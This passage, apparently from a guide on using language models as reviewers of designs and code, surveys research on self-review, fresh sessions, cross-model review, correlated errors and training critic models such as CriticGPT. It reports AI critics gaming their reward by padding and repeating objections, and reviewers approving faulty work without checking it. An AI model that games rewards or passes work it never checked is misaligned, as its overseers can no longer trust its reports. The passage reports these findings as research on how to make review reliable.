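The researchers ran 30 problems in each of 12 settings, each of which paired one of nine models with one of three kinds of problem. In 10 settings, at least one of the outside labels increased flagging by a statistically significant amount, and the most effective label in each raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of the false arithmetic claims in its own reasoning but 87% when the same claims reappeared as memory entries. In the other two settings, the models already flagged at least two-thirds of the claims when they were presented as the models' own, which left less room for an increase.

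Repeating the claim might have drawn attention to it regardless of its label, so the researchers also tried putting the second copy in the model's own reasoning. With Qwen2.5-72B, this raised flagging only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% for the memory entry. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors was also less effective than the memory entry, with three such warnings producing flagging rates of 0%, 3% and 23%.

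Relabelling did not make the final answers significantly more accurate on the two models the researchers checked. Both models had often recalculated the right value and used it without mentioning the false claim. Llama gave the right final answer in 70% of cases with no relabelling and in 57% with the memory label, a fall that could be due to chance. A silent correction is good enough for someone who wants only the answer to a sum, but the theatre's team needs the objection itself, because the flaw stays in the design document until someone reports it.

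These results come from planted claims that each model had already failed to correct once, so they do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The problem may also be smaller in models trained to reason. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 flagged every false claim under every label.

Still, presenting a draft as a document for review takes no more effort than asking the model to check what it has just written. The request should not assure the model that the draft is sound, though. In a related test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from a memory entry in 3% of cases. With an added sentence instructing it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the rate rose to 70%. A statement such as "The architect has approved these five steps" could have a similar effect.

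### What a fresh session changes

A fresh session removes the draft's history as well as its label, so the reviewer no longer sees the instructions, the abandoned versions or the reasons the model gave for its choices. Song tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced all 30 and reviewed them under four conditions, with up to three runs of each.

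| Session | What the reviewer saw | Detection rate | False-flag share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | The document only | 27.1% | 68.5% | 28.6% |
| Same, first review | The whole history | 28.3% | 73.8% | 27.1% |
| Fresh | The document and the original request | 21.8% | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Same, second review | The history and the first review | 22.7% | 79.0% | 21.7% |

The false-flag shares are probably too high, because any objection that didn't match a planted error counted as wrong, even if it described a real flaw.

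The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that a fresh session with the document alone beat all three alternatives. Song later corrected this because the significance tests had used only the first of the three runs, the only one in which the fresh session came first. In the third run of single same-session reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output and excluded them.

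In the corrected analysis, a fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The second difference is significant only if the doubtful run is included (p = 0.043), so the original claim depended on records that nobody can verify.

Language complicates even the remaining result. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the documents, while the fresh sessions replied in English. English may have helped the model, but it may also have lowered the reviews' scores, because the program that matched objections to planted errors compared their keywords with Korean descriptions. The result seems to support using a new session for a second review. The case for also using one for the first review rests more on the labelling experiment and the low cost.

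The team needs to leave only the conversation that produced the design out of the theatre's critique request, and can keep the requirements and the manual. Reviewers who saw the original request scored lower than those who saw the document alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.057).

Earlier work in the same session can also change a reviewer's judgments. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to review mathematics solutions that people had verified as correct. The models' rate of wrongly rejecting these solutions was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower when the session already contained a completed review and repair of a different solution than when it contained an unrelated exchange of similar length. The rate was lower with every model and every wording of the request.

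A reviewer that makes fewer false rejections may have become better at telling sound work from flawed work, or it may only object less readily, in which case it also misses more flaws. The researchers tested the models on flawed solutions as well and found that they objected less readily, with no detectable improvement in telling sound work from flawed work. This was not necessarily harmful, because these models had been objecting too often, and 82% of a sample of 50 false rejections were simply wrong. But it makes reviews hard to compare, so if the theatre's team wants to know which of three designs has the most problems, each design needs its own fresh session.

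A fresh session cannot supply knowledge that the model fails to apply. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 models convert short programs from Python 2, an old version of the language, to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so a converted program can run without an error message and still return different results. Among the programs with traps of this kind, the researchers' tests found 262 conversions that changed the program's behaviour. In a separate request, they gave each model the original program and the model's own conversion, without saying who wrote the conversion, and asked whether the two behaved the same.

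The models approved 83 of their own 262 faulty conversions, or 31.7%. About half approved none, while the rest approved between 21% and 100%. In one reply, the model with the 100% rate stated correctly that the two versions of the language divide whole numbers differently, but then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because the division sign was the same.

Choosing one of the stricter models would help only if it also accepts correct conversions. Running both programs on the same inputs would have settled each case without asking any model.

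### Whether a second model brings independence

A model from another company has different training, so it might notice what the writer missed. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems and reviewed both its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, and hidden tests checked whether it was correct.

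| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Most of the improvement in GPT-5.5's programs came from having any review at all. Its own review fixed 21 of its 33 failed programs, and Claude's fixed 26. The two reviewers fixed the same small number of Claude's programs, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 that had worked. In one case, it replaced a working method with one that failed the tests.

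The request may have encouraged this, because the reviewer could not object without also submitting a program. Some of the fixes may not reflect good reviewing. In one fix the researchers inspected, Claude had only removed formatting marks that kept the test program from reading the code.

Using the stronger model as the reviewer was also no better than using it as the writer. Claude alone passed 91.4% of the problems at $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer passed 89.7% at $0.44 each. A team with access to both models would have done best on these problems by having Claude write the program and skipping the review.

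A second model adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but there is much evidence that models make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. When one model marked another's answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

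Later work finds the same in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Reddy and colleagues also found that most of their 11 models failed on the same few programs.

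Written reviews seem to overlap less than this, since Zubeldia and colleagues found lower correlations between the reviewers they compared. A critique can address any part of a document, so two reviewers can differ in more ways than two models choosing from four options.

### How much a different family is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to two reviewers that miss the same flaw. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of flaws that each one misses. If the misses were independent, both would miss a share *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation ρ is the amount by which the true overlap exceeds that product, divided by √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

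share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the theatre's first reviewer misses 30% of flaws. By one measure, the average correlation between models in the researchers' experiments was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The table uses those two values to compare four possible second reviewers.

| Second reviewer | Flaws it misses | ρ | Missed by both | Share of the first reviewer's misses that it finds |
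|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally good | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% | 45% |
| Different family, equally good | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% | 52% |
| Same family, better | 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% | 58% |
| Different family, worse | 40% | 0.26 | 17.8% | 41% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.166. Switching to a reviewer from another model family helps, but raising the detection rate by ten points helps more, and a weaker model from another family is a worse reviewer than an equally good one from the same family.

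Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open models. Pairs from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. A second method gave 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families, so it is uncertain which kind of pair shares more errors. These figures come from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, and the exact correlations may not carry over to written critiques.

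Adding many more reviewers runs into the same limit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much independent information as two. How the results are combined also matters. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote discarded correct answers that only a few models gave.

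A team collecting objections should therefore check even those that only one reviewer raised. If three reviewers report the gap between steps 1 and 2 and one reports that confirmations can arrive twice, a vote would drop the objection the team is least likely to have thought of.

### Choosing a reviewer and noticing damage

If a test or calculation can settle a question, the team should run it before asking for opinions. For other questions, a reasonable rule is to use the reviewer that finds the most planted errors in similar work without raising too many false flags, and to give it a fresh session. If two reviewers are about equally good, the one from a different company than the model that wrote the work is preferable, because it is less likely to share that model's mistakes and avoids any bias the model has toward its own text.

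For the theatre, this means planting perhaps ten flaws, such as a missing refund or a timer that never starts, in copies of an older design and counting how many each candidate model finds. Ten flaws are too few to distinguish two similar models but enough to reveal a bad one. If only one model is available, a fresh session with it is the next best choice.

The reviewer should return objections without editing the draft. Many of the regressions described above happened because the same step judged the work and rewrote it. With a list of objections, a person can accept the repair to step 2 and reject a proposal to replace the whole database. Separating the two tasks matters most when the reviewer is weaker than the writer, because the reviewer may find a real flaw in work it could not safely rewrite.

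Some signs suggest that a review has made the work worse:

- A test that the old draft passed now fails. The team has to keep the old draft and run the same tests on both versions to see this.
- The reviewer changes almost everything it receives. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.
- The revision replaces a whole method when the objection concerned one detail.
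- A later round objects to something that an earlier round introduced, or restores something that it removed.
- On a few cases with known answers, the review breaks more than it fixes.

The last sign is the most reliable, but checking for it requires sound cases as well as flawed ones. A team that tests its reviewer only on broken designs will count the fixes but miss the times the reviewer would make a sound design worse. One round of review is a sensible default, with another only if the first produced a real repair that needs checking.

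## Sorting true objections from false ones

The reviewer's list will contain real flaws, false alarms, repeats and matters of taste. Before checking any of the objections, the theatre's team can estimate how many are likely to be right. That number depends on both the reviewer and how common flaws are in the work it receives.

### How often a rejection is right

Mahmud gave 12 models 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing chip circuits. Each pair held a correct and a buggy version of one design, and simulation had confirmed which was which. The models saw one version at a time and could not run it. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. The 12 models differed much more on the correct modules, wrongly rejecting between 2% and 59% of them.

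Suppose a company reviews 1,000 changes to its software, 50 of them flawed, and its reviewer catches 96.5% of the flawed ones.

| | Reviewer rejects 59% of sound changes | Reviewer rejects 2% of sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes rejected | 48 | 48 |
| Sound changes rejected | 561 | 19 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 8% | 72% |

This example combines rates for illustration. The 3.5% is the highest miss rate among the eleven models. Half of Mahmud's modules were buggy, compared with one change in twenty in this example.

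Odds give the same result. A rejection multiplies the odds of a flaw by the detection rate divided by the false-rejection rate. The odds start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A rejection by the first reviewer multiplies them by 0.965/0.59, or about 1.6, which gives roughly 1 to 12. A rejection by the second multiplies the starting odds by about 48, which gives 2.5 to 1. Perfect detection would raise the first reviewer's multiplier only to 1.7, while halving the false-rejection rate would double it.

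A channel for reports can become useless when too few of them are valid. The project behind curl, a program for transferring data, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), it stopped after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Mahmud also found that a small change to the request could reduce false rejections. The original request asked for a verdict and then a reason. When the request instead asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mainly because the model rejected fewer correct modules. On the three models that improved, moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, even without the step-by-step instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning after the verdict lowered accuracy by about 1 point. In 15 replies to the original request,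 a model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. Accuracy changed little for models that already reason at length before answering.

### Working through the list

The team can handle the objections in five steps:

1. Merge objections that describe the same flaw.
2. Look for the quoted words in the design, and ask for a sequence of events that leads to the failure. Set aside any objection that has neither.
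3. Run the sequence if a test can settle the matter.
4. Rank what remains by consequence.
5. Record each rejected objection and the reason for rejecting it.

Suppose the theatre's reviewer returns seven objections. To test them, the team writes a short program that simulates the design's five steps with invented customers and counts the tickets for each seat.

| Objection | What the team finds | Decision |
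|---|---|---|
| Two customers can both read "free" in step 1 | The program sells F12 twice | Critical, repair |
| Choosing a seat depends on unlucky timing | Same gap as above | Merge |
| A late payment can complete another customer's hold | The program issues two tickets | Critical, repair |
| A repeated confirmation sends a second ticket | The payment company's manual allows repeats, and the program issues two tickets | Critical, repair |
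| Step 5 frees the seat "after five minutes" | The design says ten | Reject as false |
| There is no backup payment company | True, but breaks neither requirement | Reject as out of scope |
| Ten minutes is too long to hold a seat | The team chose it for slow customers | Reject as a deliberate choice |

A good test for duplicate objections is whether one repair would remove both problems. Two objections to the same step may need different repairs. For example, the late payment and the repeated confirmation both concern step 4, but checking whose hold a payment completes would not stop a second copy of Anna's own confirmation from sending her another ticket.

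Duplicates also distort the count of useful objections. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studies Kleene, a review system at the Japanese company GA technologies. Kleene merges duplicate comments before showing them to a developer but keeps a separate record of each. Of 190 comments that cited a company rule and had a recorded code change, 58 pointed to the same file and line as another reviewer's comment that also had a recorded change. A single repair could therefore count as several successes.

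Even when many models agree that a problem exists, the team should still reproduce it. In one case from *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist. Even models trained as critics invent bugs, so the team should ask them for a reproduction too.

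A tool can do some of this testing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, which uses a language model to prepare code so that Eva, a program-analysis tool, can check whether a reported error is possible. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT filtered out 102 of 160 known false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. Some false alarms remained because Eva could not establish that safety checks in the code ruled out the error.

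An objection can be correct even when a test doesn't produce the failure it describes. Selling a seat twice may require two customers to click within a few milliseconds of each other, and a thousand test runs might miss that. The team should record such an objection as "not reproduced" instead of "false", and keep looking if the consequence would be serious. A one-in-ten chance of selling seats twice deserves attention before a definite mistake in the wording of an email.

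### What explanations and repairs add

The rise in false rejections described earlier, from 10.6% for a verdict alone to 16.0% with an explanation and a repair, comes from Farrag's November 2026 replication of *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* The replication tested six newer models on short programs in Python and Java. Using the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct when asked for an explanation and a repair, compared with an average of 60.7% in the first study.

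Some of those labels were wrong. One of the three original collections came with tests that its checking code never ran, so every program that loaded passed. Farrag audited the programs with stronger tests and calculated the 10.6% and 16.0% rates from those that passed. Further checks then found defects in 79 of these programs. Correcting their labels lowered the false-rejection rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. The true rates may be slightly higher, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected.

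At the corrected rates, a team could expect these results from 100 programs:

| Per 100 programs, 10 of them buggy | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Sound programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Repairs that pass the tests | None requested | 9.2 |

The longer request produces two more false rejections than the short one, but it also gives the developer a fault to inspect and a repair to try. When a reviewer correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation identified the planted defect 99.5% of the time, as judged by other models. The longer request is probably worth the extra false alarms if a person will read the objections, but the short one is better if software will use only the pass or fail result.

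Correcting the labels also lowers the estimated share of rejections that are wrong. If 10 of every 100 programs were buggy, 59% of the rejections under the longer request would be wrong according to the first audit's labels, and 35% according to the corrected ones.

Proposed repairs need to be tested separately. Of the repairs proposed for programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, 28.9% failed the tests or did not run.

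A proposed repair can also help test the objection. The method from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* runs the original program and the repaired one on the same inputs. If both pass the tests and always give the same output, the repair was unnecessary and the method overturns the rejection of the original. In Farrag's replication, a version of this filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct. In 82 others, the two programs gave different outputs on some input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and it supported the repaired program's output in 57 and the original's in 2. When the outputs differ, the team can therefore check that specific input against the requirements.

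The test has to run the work under review. Farrag also tried a coding agent that could execute programs. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own repaired version, so those runs could not show that the original was faulty. For the theatre, simulating the reviewer's improved steps would not test the team's five steps.

### What developers accept and dismiss

Developers dismiss many comments that are true. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied replies to CodeRabbit, a popular review tool, in open-source projects. Of 31,073 comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The most common reason for rejection, at 43.3%, was that the problem did not exist. In 23.7% of rejections the developer had chosen the imperfect solution on purpose, and in 18.3% the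 developer preferred another style. Another 10.0% of rejected comments were outside the purpose of the change, and 4.7% repeated something already dealt with.

Developers therefore dismissed about 24% of the comments as false (0.563 × 0.433), which is less than half of those they rejected. Because objections can be rejected for other reasons, the theatre's log needs a reason for each rejection. A false claim about step 5 counts against the reviewer, while the complaint about the ten-minute hold may be worth reconsidering if the theatre's customers change. The study covers only the 9% or so of CodeRabbit's comments that received a reply, and a model classified most of the replies, so the shares may not hold for the rest.

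The choice of measure can change the acceptance rate a great deal. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion as resolved. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But developers had also accepted the comment in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that the researchers read, so the measure can miss acceptances. It can also overcount, since closing a discussion does not establish that anyone fixed the problem (*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, 2026). The best predictor of resolution was a code change that the developer could apply directly, so resolution may reflect convenience as much as whether the comment was correct.

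Asada and colleagues also had access to the comments that Kleene withheld from developers. Kleene's reviewers withhold a comment unless they judge that the issue could cause a fault or future maintenance work, that it affects others who write the same pattern, and that the grounds would persuade the developer. Over 65 days, Kleene produced 13,287 comments and withheld about 42% of them. Of the 1,799 comments that cited a company rule, it presented 885, and 190 had a recorded code change.

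Those 190 changes can't all be counted as correct objections, because in one mode Kleene makes repairs without a developer's decision. The records also don't show whether Kleene was right to withhold the other objections. A team that lets a reviewer filter its own objections should save the withheld ones and check a sample.

None of these figures includes the flaws that a reviewer never mentioned. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained most often that AI comments missed important issues, and 54% of respondents said this happened at least half the time.

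### Testing a reviewer before trusting it

The planted-flaw test suggested earlier for choosing a reviewer also measures what it misses. In full, it has five steps:

1. Choose older designs that have worked well in use. Keep a clean copy of each as a control and plant one flaw in another copy.
2. Give each copy to the reviewer in a fresh session, with the request that the team will use for real work.
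3. Count a flaw as found only if an objection identifies it.
4. Check every objection to a clean copy, because the control may have a real flaw.
5. Report the detection rate and the false-rejection rate together, with the number of cases behind each.

Zubeldia and colleagues used a similar arrangement with scientific papers. The third step matters because a reviewer can reject flawed work for the wrong reason. For example, Llama 3.3 70B classified 74% of Mahmud's buggy modules as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them.

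*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference with solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had checked the solutions and described the errors. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but it identified the actual error less often. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, compared with 26% for a comparison group of human experts. These models are old now, but a test that scores only verdicts would still not show whether a model had found the actual error.

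Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Recchia and colleagues warn that introducing flaws is partly artificial and that the mix of errors may differ from what reviewers see in practice. Mahmud compared the two kinds on 42 chip designs, each with a real bug in one version and a planted bug in another. The 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Each planted bug changed a single operation, such as a comparison, while most of the real ones came from code that another model had written and that looked plausible throughout. The theatre's team should therefore include flaws from its own history, using old, unrepaired versions of its designs.

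Wrong labels can also distort the test. Mahmud found six "buggy" modules that failed only because of how the simulator worked. Before they were removed, these modules accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to miss.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked the labels of all 90 software changes in their test. They changed eight labels from "wrong" to "correct" and three from "correct" to "wrong". Rechecking only the labels the AI reviewer disagreed with would have favoured the reviewer, since any correction would have turned an apparent mistake into a success.

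Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer that raises no false objections on 30 sound designs could still have a false-rejection rate of about 10%. At that rate, only a third of its rejections in the example of 1,000 changes would be right.

### When the reviewer finds nothing

An empty critique also changes the odds that an item is flawed. The new odds equal the old odds times the share of flawed items that the reviewer passes, divided by the share of sound items that it passes.

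Shen and colleagues tested reviewers on 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5, run at medium effort (a setting for how much work the model does), passed 26 of the 55 wrong changes (47%) and 33 of the 35 correct ones (94%). The multiplier is 0.47/0.94, or about 0.5, so a pass halved the odds that a change was wrong. If one change in six is wrong before review, about one in eleven of those that pass is still wrong.

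The study's three Claude 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, each accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every effort level tested. Mahmud's reviewers missed far fewer bugs, but the Django changes had already been through tests that would have caught the more obvious mistakes. Similarly, if colleagues have already examined a design, a late review may miss more of its remaining flaws than a test with planted errors suggests.

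The 45% may be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, a model judged that the original request did not require the behaviour the failing test checked, so some of the passes may have been reasonable.

A reviewer can also pass a change after doing almost no work. At low effort, Opus passed 18 changes without any reasoning, and 6 of those passes were wrong. Asking the same reviewer again may not help, since none of 20 repeated Opus reviews at high effort changed the verdict.

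The theatre's team should therefore read the session's record before relying on "No problems found". If the reviewer ran the five steps with late, repeated and missing confirmations and counted the tickets each time, that result is fairly good evidence about those cases. It is weak evidence about a cancelled performance if the reviewer never tried one.

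## Training a model to criticise

Training changes which critiques a model is likely to write, whereas a prompt can only bring out those that are already fairly likely. Training takes thousands of examples or ratings, so the theatre's team is unlikely to do it for one booking system. Companies that build language models have a stronger reason to, because they depend on people to rate answers during post-training, and people overlook errors in answers that read well. If a trained critic model points out the errors, the ratings should improve, and so may the models that learn from them.

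Training can also make up for a smaller model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues compared models of several sizes in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They estimated that a model without this training would need about 30 times as much pretraining to catch as many planted bugs as their trained critic did.

### Learning from critiques that people wrote

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to imitate people's critiques of short summaries. The model also learned to write summaries, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to judge whether a critique was helpful. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

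The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw the model's critiques, sampled at eight temperatures with duplicates removed. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious ones rose too.

A longer list could also mean that people had accepted false critiques. To check, the researchers used summaries in which the writers had hidden a flaw. People found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so the longer lists were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

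The same study measured whether a model can recognise flaws that it does not put into words. The model wrote two summaries of the same text, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first used the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked if a summary was flawed. The second used a person's judgement of whether the model's critique of each summary was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better summaries, the model's yes/no answers contain information that its critiques leave out.

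Choosing summaries by the model's yes/no answers gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. Critiques did better on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions. One reason may be that an oracle checked each critique there, so a wrong guess did little harm. The gap on summaries is also hard to interpret, because a yes/no answer can rely on clues that are not flaws. The researchers suggest that the model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often drew criticism, which a critique could not state as a fault.

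### Critiques directed by written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human critiques with a short list of written principles. The aim was to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any as harmful.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that invited harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then prompted to identify how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it replies that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite its answer, it advises against the idea. They repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.

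A user can run the same loop of draft, critique and revision without training a model. Here, the researchers trained a new model on the revised answers without the critiques, so it learned to avoid the faults but not to describe them.

When the researchers skipped the critiques and asked directly for a revision, small models gave more harmful answers, but large models did about as well as before. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. A better revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique was right, which is a problem if critics are rewarded for the improvements that follow.

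### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT at OpenAI from a GPT-4 model. It learned from people's ratings of critiques, most of which came from this procedure:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes the bug as a reviewer would.
2. Models write critiques of the altered program. The contractor compares three of them with the description from step 1. The ratings cover whether each critique mentions the bug, how complete it is, whether it contains false or trivial complaints, and how good it is overall.
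3. Another model, called a reward model, learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that critiques with high predicted ratings become more likely.

In one example, the original function made a list of separate empty lists. The altered version repeated a single list, so a change to any entry would change them all. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

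A known bug makes rating easier, because the contractor can immediately see whether a critique mentions it. Critics trained without the altered programs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less often about critiques of unaltered code.

When CriticGPT reviews a program, a search lets the user trade completeness against accuracy. The software makes the critic quote passages from the program and comment on each one. It generates 28 samples and keeps the critique with the highest score:

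score = predicted rating + *k* × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique of the theatre's draft quotes two steps and has a predicted rating of 1.0, while another quotes five steps and has a predicted rating of 0.4. If *k* is 0.1, the scores are 1.2 and 0.9, and the search keeps the short critique. If *k* is 0.3, the scores are 1.6 and 1.9, and the search keeps the long one. The long critique is more likely to mention the double-booking, but also to report a problem that does not exist. The researchers tried four values of *k* and did not know which balance would help raters most.

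Raters preferred model-written critiques to contractors' critiques in 63% of cases for programs with ChatGPT's own errors, and in more than 80% for programs with planted bugs. The planted bugs resemble the critic model's training data, which probably gives it an advantage. The test on ChatGPT's own errors may favour people, because it included only errors that a person had already caught.

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They still found far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. Their reviews were shorter, and they sometimes didn't know the software library a program used. McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely outperform the models.

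The researchers also formed teams by giving contractors CriticGPT's critiques to edit. The teams' critiques were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained invented or trivial problems less often than CriticGPT's critiques, but more often than those of contractors working alone. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mainly helped by removing bad objections, and the teams probably missed the flaws that CriticGPT missed.

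CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a person reread the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of cases the problem led them to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference may arise because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

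The test programs were short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines. The theatre's late-payment flaw is a small example of such a bug, because steps 4 and 5 cause it together and neither looks wrong alone.

### Rewarding the verdict

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers have looked for rewards that software can calculate. The simplest approach is to reward a critic for a correct verdict. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems and judge each of its own steps. Part of the reward depended on whether the model judged its final answer correctly.

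After reinforcement learning, the model detected 42.6% of wrong answers, up from 11.4%, but it also rejected 10.2% of correct answers, up from 1.2%. Each rejection therefore became weaker evidence of an error, multiplying the odds of one by about 4.2 instead of 9.5.

A verdict has only two possible values, so a critic can get it right by luck or for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers, explain the comparison and name the better one. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution but wrote that both were accurate, although according to the human critique the other answer contained historical errors.

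Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques with 26% of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with 34%. Both models are old now, but rewarding only the verdict would reinforce such critiques in any model.

### Rewarding agreement with people

Wang and colleagues added a reward for agreement with a critique that a person had written about the same two answers. Another model extracts the main points from both critiques and counts the matches. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's points that match the person's. Recall, *R*, is the share of the person's points that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

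F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a person lists four flaws in the theatre's draft, and the critic makes three objections, two of which match. Then precision *P* is 2/3, recall *R* is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.57. A critic that made 40 objections and covered all four flaws would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 only 0.18.

The researchers had first rewarded the critic for recall alone. It learned to write a large number of objections, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. When the reward was F1, the critic eventually learned to repeat identical objections during long training runs, presumably because the model counting the matches gave credit for each copy. The researchers then told that model to check for repetition first. A reward based on the number of matches has to count only distinct objections to avoid encouraging repetition.

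In the final version, a critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its F1 is above 0.5. It receives nothing for a wrong verdict, however well its points match, because a critique that leads to a wrong verdict is almost always flawed.

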